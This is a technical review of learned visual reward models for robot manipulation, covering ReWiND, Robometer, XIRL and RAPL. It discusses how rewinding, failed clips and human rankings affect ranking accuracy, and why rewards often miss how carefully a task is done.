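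If a ten-frame video of a robot picking up a cup is stopped at frame 6 and rewound three frames, the sequence becomes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 3, and the targets climb from 0.1 to 0.6 and fall back to 0.3. If the gripper has just closed on the cup at frame 6, the result looks rather like the robot dropping the cup. In training, each video had an 80% chance of being rewound. For a tenth of the rewound videos, only the last three frames ran backwards, to imitate attempts that nearly succeed. The researchers also paired some videos with the wrong instruction and set the target to 0.

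Rewinding would not help XIRL or VIP, which score one image at a time, because frame 5 has the target 0.5 whether the video plays forward or in reverse. Even for a model that reads a sequence, reversed drops can look physically wrong. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is harmless because a robot will never produce the impossible sequences, but that does not establish whether the model recognizes the drops that do occur.

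Rewinding improved how well the reward model ranked attempts at 17 simulated tasks it had not seen. The attempts at each task included failures, near successes and successes, all from an agent at different stages of its training. The rank correlation was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without. The best existing reward tested, a version of LIV trained further on the same demonstrations, reached 0.47.

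Another comparison shows that a model can improve on the usual test while getting worse at ranking attempts. The released model marks only the first frame's position, so that it can't simply count frames. Marking every frame's position raised the score on the usual test, rank correlation with time on successful videos of new tasks, from 0.79 to 0.85, but lowered the correlation for ranking attempts from 0.82 to 0.71.

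With ReWiND's reward, simulated robots succeeded 79% of the time on eight new tasks, about twice as often as with the next best reward. On a pair of real arms, an hour of practice raised the average success rate over five tasks from 12% to 68%. All these robots started from policies already trained on demonstrations and received a bonus for success in addition to the progress reward. On the real arms, a person watching gave the bonus. The bonus alone can't explain the result, because simulated robots that received only the bonus hardly ever succeeded.

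ReWiND learns from robot recordings, not videos of people. It trained on about 356,000 of them, plus a few demonstrations per task from the robot that would use the reward. Without those demonstrations, its correlation for ranking attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.18. ReWiND generalizes to new tasks on a familiar robot, whereas XIRL transfers to an unfamiliar body.

### Learning from comparisons

Rewinding a video imitates lost progress, but not other failures, such as a robot picking up the wrong object. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than RRM-Bench-1K, therefore adds real failures to the training videos. Nobody knows the right progress value for each frame of a failed attempt, in which the robot may advance, slip back and advance again, but it is easy to say that a failed attempt is worse than a successful one.

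Robometer is a vision-language model with four billion parameters that can take an instruction and two videos as input. It predicts progress and success for each frame of one video, and also predicts which of the two videos does the task better. Successful videos train all three outputs, while failed videos without progress labels train only the comparison. Every video is cut to eight frames so the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

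The training pairs come in three kinds: a better and a worse attempt at the same task, a video of the requested task and one of a different task, and a successful video and its rewound version. The data include over a million recordings of people and 21 robots. About 140,000 of these come from collections that mix successes with failures.

To find out what the comparisons and the failures contribute, the researchers trained versions without them and tested all the versions on recordings from new scenes. Kendall's tau here measures how well the final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts.

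| Robometer trained on | Value-order correlation | Kendall's tau | Final score, success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in successful videos | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failed videos | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed videos | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Tau doubled, while value-order correlation, which is computed on successful videos, hardly changed. A model trained only on progress in successful videos has an excellent value-order correlation but barely distinguishes success from failure.

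Artificial failures mattered at least as much as real ones. Leaving out the rewound videos lowered tau from 0.64 to 0.48, whereas leaving out the pairs of better and worse attempts lowered it to 0.59. Showing the model both videos at once also helped. When it scored each video separately and then compared the scores, as X-RLHF does, tau was only 0.33.

Here, better ranking did go with better learning. On two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, robots learned fastest with the version that had the highest tau. This is compatible with the X-MAGICAL result because Liang and colleagues compared final scores, which a false rise at the end of a failure would distort, and they tested variants of one model rather than six different kinds of reward.

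Robometer's rewards also improved a robot policy called π0 on a real arm. The policy's success rate at moving a bowl from a dish rack to the table rose from 20% to 85% in about 45 minutes, compared with 55% using RoboReward. Each success rate comes from 20 trials. In both cases, the reward model determined when the task was done, and people only reset the scene. RoboReward often gave the highest score for handling the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

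Robometer transfers to some robots absent from its training data, with a tau of 0.87 on the SO-101 arm and 0.57 on a Trossen robot. On the SO-101, its reward also worked better than RoboReward's for learning from a fixed mixture of good and poor recordings.

The contribution of human video is less clear. The training data include about 37,000 clips from EPIC-KITCHENS, along with sets in which people and robots do the same tasks. The kitchen clips have unreliable descriptions and end points, so the researchers use them only to train the comparisons. In early experiments, they found that training on EPIC-KITCHENS alone helped predict rewards for robots, while training on EgoDex, another collection of human video, did not. They suspect this is because the kitchens are varied and cluttered. But they give no figures for these experiments and no results for a full model trained without human video,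 so the footage of people may contribute little to the transfer to new robots.

Robometer can still give wrong rewards. Its eight frames may skip a decisive moment in a long task, its training data may lack rare kinds of failure, and a slipping grip is invisible until the object moves.

### Filtering, rating and adding failed clips

For an XIRL-style goal-distance reward, removing the failures is the best option if enough successes remain, since XIRL trained on successes beat all three remedies. Sorting the clips can be quick because the last few seconds usually show whether the task is done. For pouring, someone should also check that the container is in view and that the liquid didn't end up on the table.

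A successful clip can run past the end of the task because operators often return the robot to its resting position before they stop recording. The last frame may then show the arm far from the objects. Liang and colleagues watched ten clips from each source, marked when the task was complete, and used those times to set one cutoff for the whole source. This took about two minutes. The same trimming would improve a goal embedding made from last frames.

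Automatic labels need checking too. In one of Robometer's data sources, robots practised on their own and a vision-language model judged the results. Some clips showed tasks that were impossible in the scene, and the model misjudged others. Filtering removed 45% of the clips.

If too few successes remain, one can rate every clip by how far it gets through the task and align only clips with the same rating. Of the remedies with good results so far, this takes the least effort. Each rating group should contain several bodies. If the people mostly succeed and the robot mostly fails, the top group will contain only hands and the bottom group only grippers, and TCC will never compare the two. The goal frames must still come from confirmed successes.

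The same imbalance is dangerous when the model learns from comparisons between successes and failures. If every pair shows a person succeeding and a robot failing, the model can get every comparison right by scoring human hands above robot arms, and its reward would then be useless to the robot. It is safer to pair attempts by the same body in front of the same camera, and to include human failures and robot successes, even if there are only a few. Robometer takes a similar precaution by drawing both videos from the same dataset in half of its different-task pairs, so that the model can't rely on how each dataset looks.

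Users can adapt a model such as Robometer with their own failure data. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on about 11,000 robot successes, failures and corrections, using a light method that needs only one graphics card, and its tau rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The same fine-tuning of the underlying vision-language model, without Robometer's training, gave a tau of 0.07, even though its value-order correlation was a respectable 0.70.

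Whichever method the builder chooses, they should keep some failed clips out of training. These should include attempts that end with the arm where it would be after a success, because XIRL's encoder confused such endings with successful ones, and a robot can reach them without doing the task.

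## Tasks judged by how they are done

A robot can complete a task and still do it badly. It may set glasses down so hard that one in fifty cracks, or hand someone a knife blade first. Adding failed demonstrations to the training videos doesn't address this, because these careless attempts succeed. They differ from good attempts only in how the task is done, and an encoder trained to ignore who performs a task may also ignore that difference.

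### Equal embeddings give equal rewards

Suppose a careful run produces images x_1, …, x_T, a careless run produces images y_1, …, y_T, and φ(x_t) = φ(y_t) at every step t. A reward computed only from these embeddings, perhaps together with those of a goal or demonstration shared by both runs, is the same for both runs, so it cannot rank the careful one higher. This holds for tracking, goal-distance and distance-reduction rewards, and also for a neural network trained on thousands of human ratings, if the embeddings are its only input.

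The argument applies only when two runs have equal embeddings at every step. It doesn't cover a slow run and a fast run through the same positions, because their embeddings match only at different times. It also doesn't cover a reward with another input, such as a force sensor. Some formulas need much less, though. Undiscounted distance reduction gives two runs equal totals whenever they have the same first distance and the same last distance, which is why the careful run and the hasty run both totaled 9.

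Real encoders are only partly invariant, so the embeddings of a careful and a careless run will usually differ a little. If they differ by at most ε at each step, then by the triangle inequality their distances to the goal also differ by at most ε. Over T steps, the totals of an unsquared goal-distance reward can differ by at most T·ε. With ε = 0.02 and 50 steps, that is 1, less than a robot gains by skipping a single step at distance 3. The careless run may even score higher. A robot that holds a knife by the blade hides the blade from the camera, which could move its embedding away from the goal.

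The time-contrastive encoder of Sermanet and colleagues kept some information about how a task was done. In their pose study the embedding preserved posture, and in their pouring study it usually captured whether the hand was touching the container. It was much less reliable about the container's angle, even though the test used only four angles, 45 degrees apart. A careful pour may differ from a careless one by a few degrees. Equality is therefore too strong an assumption for this encoder, but the differences it preserved are coarse.

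### Where the manner gets lost

If a reward scores a careless run as highly as a careful one, the cause may be the encoder, the use of single images, the reward formula or the camera. Each needs a different fix, so it helps to find the cause before changing anything.

When a robot hands someone a knife, the safe grip leaves the handle free for the other person. Human hands and robot grippers hold knives differently, so training the encoder to align the two favors embeddings that leave out the grip. To check for this fault, a builder can freeze the encoder, label a few hundred frames by which end of the knife faces the receiver, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the embedding. The test frames should come from separate runs. If the classifier does no better than chance, but one trained on features from an ordinary image network works, the encoder has dropped the grip.

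A successful classifier shows that the information is present in the embedding, but not that it affects the reward. If the grip changes one number in the embedding by 0.1 while the handover moves the embedding by 10, the grip adds 0.01 to a squared distance of 100. Sermanet and colleagues' attribute test was stricter because it looked up nearest neighbours, so an attribute counted only if it influenced the distance.

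A single image does not show speed. A glass two centimetres above a table looks much the same whether it is descending at 5 or 50 centimetres per second, so a reward that scores each image separately treats the two cases alike. A reward based on distance to the goal even favours the faster descent, because it penalises every time step spent away from the goal. In XIRL's sweeping experiments, Zakka and colleagues gave the policy three successive states at a time so that it could work out velocities, but the encoder used to compute the reward received only one image. The policy could therefore control its speed, but it was not rewarded for moving gently.

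A builder can test for this by scoring gentle and hard placements with both the original encoder and one that processes short clips. An easier test is to remove two of every three frames from a gentle recording, so that the glass appears to descend three times as fast. A clip-based score should change, but a single-image encoder must give the remaining frames the same scores as before.

The reward formula can discard information that the encoder has kept. A robot carrying a full cup might tilt it halfway across the room and level it again. Even if the embedding records the tilt, a reward based on undiscounted distance reduction gives the same total with or without it. One can test for this by keeping the encoder and the recordings but changing the formula, for example to a tracking reward. If a careful run now scores clearly higher than a careless one, the old formula was discarding the difference.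 The runs should move at the same pace, since tracking also penalizes differences in timing. A formula can even penalize care, since a robot with a slipping object may need to back away and grasp it again. Liang and colleagues point out that a distance between embeddings can count this as lost progress.

Finally, the camera may not have recorded the difference. A cloth pressed on a table with 2 newtons can look like one pressed with 20, and a hot pan can look like a cold one. A builder can test for this by asking people to pick out the harder wipe from the videos. If they can't, but force sensor readings easily distinguish the runs, the reward needs those readings as input. This check should come first, because changing the encoder or the reward formula can't recover information that isn't in the images.

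### A collision with a drawer

An example from Zakka and colleagues shows both the value and the weakness of rewarding progress alone. They used an encoder trained on videos of people to plot XIRL's reward for recorded runs of a simulated arm meant to open a drawer. In one failed run, the arm collided with the drawer. The environment's reward stayed at zero, but XIRL gave partial reward, which they attribute to the arm's correct movement towards the drawer.

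The paper presents reward for approaching the drawer as an advantage, and early in learning it is one, because an arm that gets close to a drawer is more likely to learn to open it than an arm that never moves. But the arm gets this reward whether it then grasps the drawer or crashes into it. The environment's reward has a similar gap, since it gives zero both to an arm that crashes and to one that stays still. The example is a single plotted run, so it doesn't show that a trained robot would learn to collide with drawers. A collision does no damage in simulation, but it could break a real drawer or arm.

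Sermanet and colleagues checked the pouring robot by weighing the beads, which also leaves out how the robot moved. A jerky pour and a smooth one count the same if both deliver 150 grams. The tracking reward may well have favoured the smoother motion in the human video, but the weight can't show whether it did.

### Teaching the encoder what a person cares about

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, tested directly whether a visual reward can reflect preferences about the path. Their method is called RAPL, for Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning. A person ranks three videos, and training adjusts the encoder to match the ranking. If video i is the anchor and video j resembles it more than video k does in the ways that matter to the person, training increases

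e^(−d(i,j)) / (e^(−d(i,j)) + e^(−d(i,k))).

Both distances start at the anchor, unlike in the formula printed for XTriplets.

The distance d between two whole videos is computed by optimal transport. Each video becomes a set of embeddings whose weights sum to 1, and d is the lowest cost of moving one video's weight onto the other's. This cost depends on how far apart the embeddings are. After training, each frame of a robot's run gets a reward equal to minus the cost of moving that frame's weight onto the frames of a preferred video.

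Suppose the embedding has two numbers, one for progress and one that is 1 when the object is in a forbidden area. A preferred video passes through (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), while the robot passes through (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 0). If frames are compared by straight-line distance, the optimal plan matches them in order, with an average distance of (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5. A run that makes the same progress but avoids the area has an average distance of 0. Undiscounted distance reduction gives both runs a total of 3, so in this example only the frame-matching formula distinguishes them.

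However, optimal transport ignores the order of the frames. A run that visits the same places in reverse also has a transport cost of 0. So does a run at half the speed throughout, because each place still has the same share of the weight. The cost depends on which places a robot visits and how it divides its time among them, but not on its order or overall speed unless the embeddings already contain them.

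*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work, prints d with a minus sign in front of the transport cost. If the cost is a distance, as the text suggests, the minus sign belongs in the reward rather than in d, where it would train the encoder to push similar videos apart.

#### Simulated preferences

The 2023 experiments adapted X-MAGICAL, the sweeping benchmark built for XIRL. In one task, the robot had to push an object to a goal without entering an off-limits zone. In the other, it had to push two objects together instead of one at a time. A program ranked the videos using a hand-written reward, so the rankings contained no human disagreement.

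RAPL learned from 150 ranked triplets. One baseline was an XIRL-style reward, which used a TCC encoder trained on 500 demonstrations. The other was a network that learned from the same triplets as RAPL to score images directly. A run succeeded only if it reached the goal and respected the preference. Agents trained with RAPL succeeded about 80% of the time when the preference was to avoid a forbidden zone and 60% when it was to group the objects, roughly the same as agents trained on the hand-written reward. The XIRL-style reward was high even for runs that approached the goal through the forbidden zone or with the objects apart.

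This comparison changed both the encoder and the formula, so it doesn't show which caused the poor result. A second experiment used optimal transport with several different encoders to train a simulated Franka arm to push objects together. The arm succeeded about 70% of the time with RAPL's encoder but hardly exceeded 10% with encoders from TCC, R3M and general image training, so a formula that compares whole paths was not enough by itself. RAPL's reward had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the hand-written reward, against 0.03 for R3M's. With only 25 triplets, RAPL still had a success rate of about 45%.

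The preferences also carried over to other bodies. A reward learned from videos of the short stick trained the medium stick to group objects about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the short stick itself. Tian and colleagues explain that the longer stick can keep the objects together more easily. The preference was about how the objects moved, so it applied to both sticks.

#### Rankings from a real user

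The 2024 study replaced the program with a user and the simulation with a real Franka arm. The user wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle, hold a bag of chips by its edges, and pick up a fork by its handle and place it gently in a bowl. A policy trained on 100 demonstrations of each task could do the tasks, but often not the way the user wanted. RAPL learned a reward from 20 of the user's rankings, and the researchers used it to generate 200 more rankings for adjusting the policy.

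The table gives the share of 15 test setups in which the user approved of the robot's behaviour. All three learned rewards use optimal transport.

| | Original policy | 100 human rankings | RAPL, 20 human rankings | TCC | R3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Chips | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

A difference of 0.1 is only one or two setups, so RAPL's lead over TCC on the chips means little, but its lead on the cup and the fork is more convincing. Direct reward learning from the same 20 rankings gave 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, little or no improvement on the original policy. Training the encoder first therefore made better use of the rankings, which are slow to collect. Tian and colleagues report that collecting 200 for one task takes about a day.

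Most of what the user asked for is visible in a single image, such as which part of the cup the gripper is holding. The fork task is the only one that explicitly requires gentleness, and the only one where RAPL did worse than a baseline that used 100 human rankings. Even in that task, dropping the fork from too high is as much a matter of position as of speed. The user ranked the robot's own attempts, so the real experiments didn't test a change of body either. RAPL is good evidence that a visual reward can learn preferences about paths and grasps, but it provides little evidence about force.

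### Do newer reward models notice care?

Large models trained to judge robots in general could in principle recognize careless work without new rankings for every task. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three of them with human judgements of real robot runs: ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine, and GVL using GPT-5, which is older than the GPT-6.1 Sol used in the newer benchmarks. The human evaluators considered success as well as features such as grasp stability and unsafe contact.

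The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement fell to the low or middle 60s for pouring and reorienting objects, and to 52% to 62% for using tools. Manner doesn't explain all of this drop, because the human scores also included success and partial success, and the researchers totalled each model's reward over the whole run. Totals depend on how long a run lasts and when it makes progress, so a model might rank two runs wrongly even if it scored each moment sensibly.

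In one run, a robot was instructed to lift a lid and put it on the table without colliding with a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still predicted high rewards, so a missing instruction doesn't explain the error. In another run, a robot poured nuts onto a plate and spilled some outside it, while the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. The spill was visible, so this error wasn't caused by a missing view.

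Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of bad behaviour in the training data. They found that including videos of real failures in GVL's prompt brought its scores closer to human preferences and reduced serious false positives. ReWiND makes artificial failures by reversing videos of successes, but a reversed video shows a lid hitting a bowl only if the original did.

### Scoring quality separately from success

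Other researchers no longer expect one number to measure both the result of a task and how it was done. In *Eval-Actions*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) collected more than 13,000 runs of real robots, including 2,800 failures. Ten experts watched a subset of the runs and scored each from 1 to 10 for success, smoothness, visible collisions and efficiency. The experts agreed closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 between one expert's scores and those of the others. AutoEval, a model that receives video and a summary of the robot's movements, reached a correlation of 0.81 with the experts.

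People can therefore judge quality consistently from video, and a model can learn much of that judgement. But success is part of the score, so some of AutoEval's 0.81 correlation could come from telling successes from failures. A correlation computed only on successful runs would better measure whether it recognizes how a task was done. The experts also worked from video, and Liu and colleagues state that the collision criterion is not a complete safety check. The efficiency criterion rewards speed, but a full cup should be moved slowly. Human video contains no robot joint data, so AutoEval can't be applied unchanged to a person's demonstration.

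Several benchmarks judge how a task is done separately from whether it succeeds. *Beyond Success* (2025) takes eight simulated tasks whose demonstrations all count as successful and judges those demonstrations for "elegance", including whether the robot avoids collisions and follows the intended steps. *RoboEval* (2025) measures efficiency, stability and the coordination of two arms apart from success. *Shades of Success* (2026) grades the geometric precision of the robot's interactions with objects, without human quality labels.

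When a task depends on force, it is essential to judge completion separately from quality. In *A Hierarchical Approach to Imitation Learning for Manipulation Tasks* (2026), a robot separates a sheet along a set outline, which requires a force that varies over time. A run counts as complete if the sheet comes apart fully without a safety stop or human help. It counts as successful only if it also scores at least 2 out of 3 for quality. A human evaluator assigned that score after each run, using force logs as well as video from several cameras.

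### Why a robot should not simply copy the manner

A reward should ignore some details of how a person does a task, because a robot may be unable to copy them. For example, a reward that required scooping up all five pens at once would make an easy task impossible for a two-fingered gripper. Liu and colleagues apply the same principle in RoboValue, saying that a reward should give equal credit for a sub-task whichever arm performs it, as long as the result meets the requirements.

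It is hard to decide which differences in how a task is done are harmless. In XIRL's version of X-MAGICAL, pushing blocks one at a time is a legitimate strategy for a small body, and the reward should not penalise it. In RAPL's version, the same behaviour violates the user's preference. Neither choice is wrong, because the answer depends on what the user wants, which more video would not settle.

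Even when everyone agrees that the robot should be gentle, it can't copy the force a person uses. Suppose a hand and a gripper each hold a 300-gram cup between two surfaces. Friction must support the cup's weight of about 2.9 newtons, so the squeezing force F has to satisfy 2·μ·F ≥ 2.9, where μ is the coefficient of friction. The hand needs 1.5 newtons if μ = 1 for soft skin, while the gripper needs 4.9 newtons if μ = 0.3 for its smooth plastic pads. A robot that matched the person's force would drop the cup. If its pads are also narrower than fingertips, the larger force acts on a smaller area and is more likely to crush something soft.

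The designer therefore has to describe the manner in terms that apply to both the person and the robot, usually terms that describe the object. For example, whether a full cup spills depends on how it accelerates. At a steady sideways acceleration a, the liquid's surface tilts by a slope of a/g, where g is gravitational acceleration. In a cup 8 centimetres wide, the liquid rises at one edge by 4·a/g centimetres. If the surface starts 1 centimetre below the rim, the liquid spills once a exceeds g/4, or about 2.5 metres per second squared. Sloshing lowers this limit, but the limit is the same whether a hand or a gripper carries the cup.

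Some preferences don't transfer directly from human videos to robots. For example, someone may want a robot to move slowly near a child because fast movement is frightening. The right speed then depends on the robot's size and appearance, so finding it requires asking people about the robot itself.

### Choosing a remedy

Human comparisons suit preferences that people can see but can't easily write down. Each comparison should show two successful runs by the same body that differ in manner. If the preferred run also gets further through the task, the encoder can match the ranking by representing only progress. RAPL's results suggest that a few dozen rankings may be enough to learn a visible preference on one task, but more rankings won't help if the user can't see the difference in the video.

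A tracking reward restores the path without rankings, but it also makes the robot copy the person's pace and arbitrary choices. Tracking one of the robot's own good runs avoids much of this problem. *Learning Robust Execution in Robotic Manipulation with Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a run in progress with the robot's successful reference runs. It monitors smoothness separately, since a robot can move smoothly towards the wrong target. When quality drops, the system returns the robot to an earlier good state and continues from there.

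When a designer can measure a quantity, such as tilt, acceleration or force, a separate penalty is more direct than relying on the encoder to detect it. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) scores progress, goal correctness, manipulation quality, safety and stability separately, using signals that include contact records and statistics of the robot's actions. With separate scores, a designer can also see whether a robot is making progress at the expense of safety.

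A penalty must be large enough to make careless behaviour score worse than the careful alternative. In RAPL, the simulated user's reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal, with a further 2 subtracted whenever the object is too close to the forbidden zone. Suppose a shortcut spends four steps in the zone, which subtracts 8, while the way round takes ten extra steps at an average distance of 1, which subtracts 10. Without a discount, the best policy takes the shortcut. The penalty also mustn't be potential-based, because potential-based shaping leaves optimal policies unchanged, so careless behaviour that was optimal before would stay optimal.

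The robot can't trade away a hard limit like this. The controller can cap the arm's speed near a person or stop the arm when the contact force passes a threshold, whatever the learned reward is. Hard limits also protect people and objects during early training, when the robot hasn't yet learned to avoid penalties. But a strict limit can make the task impossible, as a 1.5-newton cap on grip force would for the plastic gripper. For knives, heat and contact with people, the builder should still start with limits and use the learned reward only within them.

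Touch sensors can provide information the camera misses, though there is little data to learn from. Of the six earlier robot datasets that Liu and colleagues list alongside their own, only RH20T records force and sound. Liang and colleagues mention a method, TaRL, that estimates progress from tactile maps, but measuring progress doesn't account for gentleness, which the designer would have to add. A force sensor on the robot also can't measure how hard the person in the video pressed.

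Sound is more promising for learning from people, because many videos have a soundtrack and a glass makes more noise when set down hard. Sermanet and colleagues say their time-contrastive loss applies to simultaneous views or "modalities", so in principle it could pair an image with the sound at the same moment. They didn't test this, and a metal gripper sounds different from a hand, so the encoder would again have to handle differences between bodies.

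Written instructions are the easiest remedy to add but currently the least reliable. The instruction about the bowl stated the constraint plainly, but the models still rewarded the collision. A builder who relies on words such as "gently" should first check how the model scores pairs of runs that reach the same result, one gently and one roughly.

### Can the result alone decide?

Before choosing any of these remedies, a builder can check whether the task needs one:

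1. Photograph the finished scene, including everything that the robot could have damaged or dirtied.
2. Describe the worst run that could have ended in exactly that photograph.
3. If that run would be acceptable, a reward based on the result is enough.
4. If it wouldn't be, look for a measurement after the task that would expose it, such as weighing the contents or inspecting the object for cracks. If there is one, make it part of the result.
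5. If the bad run leaves no trace, the reward or a separate limit has to use information from during the run.

Putting pens in a cup passes at step 3, unless the pens are fragile. Pouring passes if the photograph includes the table around the container. Setting down a glass probably shouldn't pass at step 4, even though an inspection would find a crack, because a robot that slams down fifty glasses may break only one. The other 49 runs would earn full reward and teach it to keep slamming. Handing over a knife goes to step 5, because a photograph of the person safely holding the knife looks the same whichever end the robot offered.
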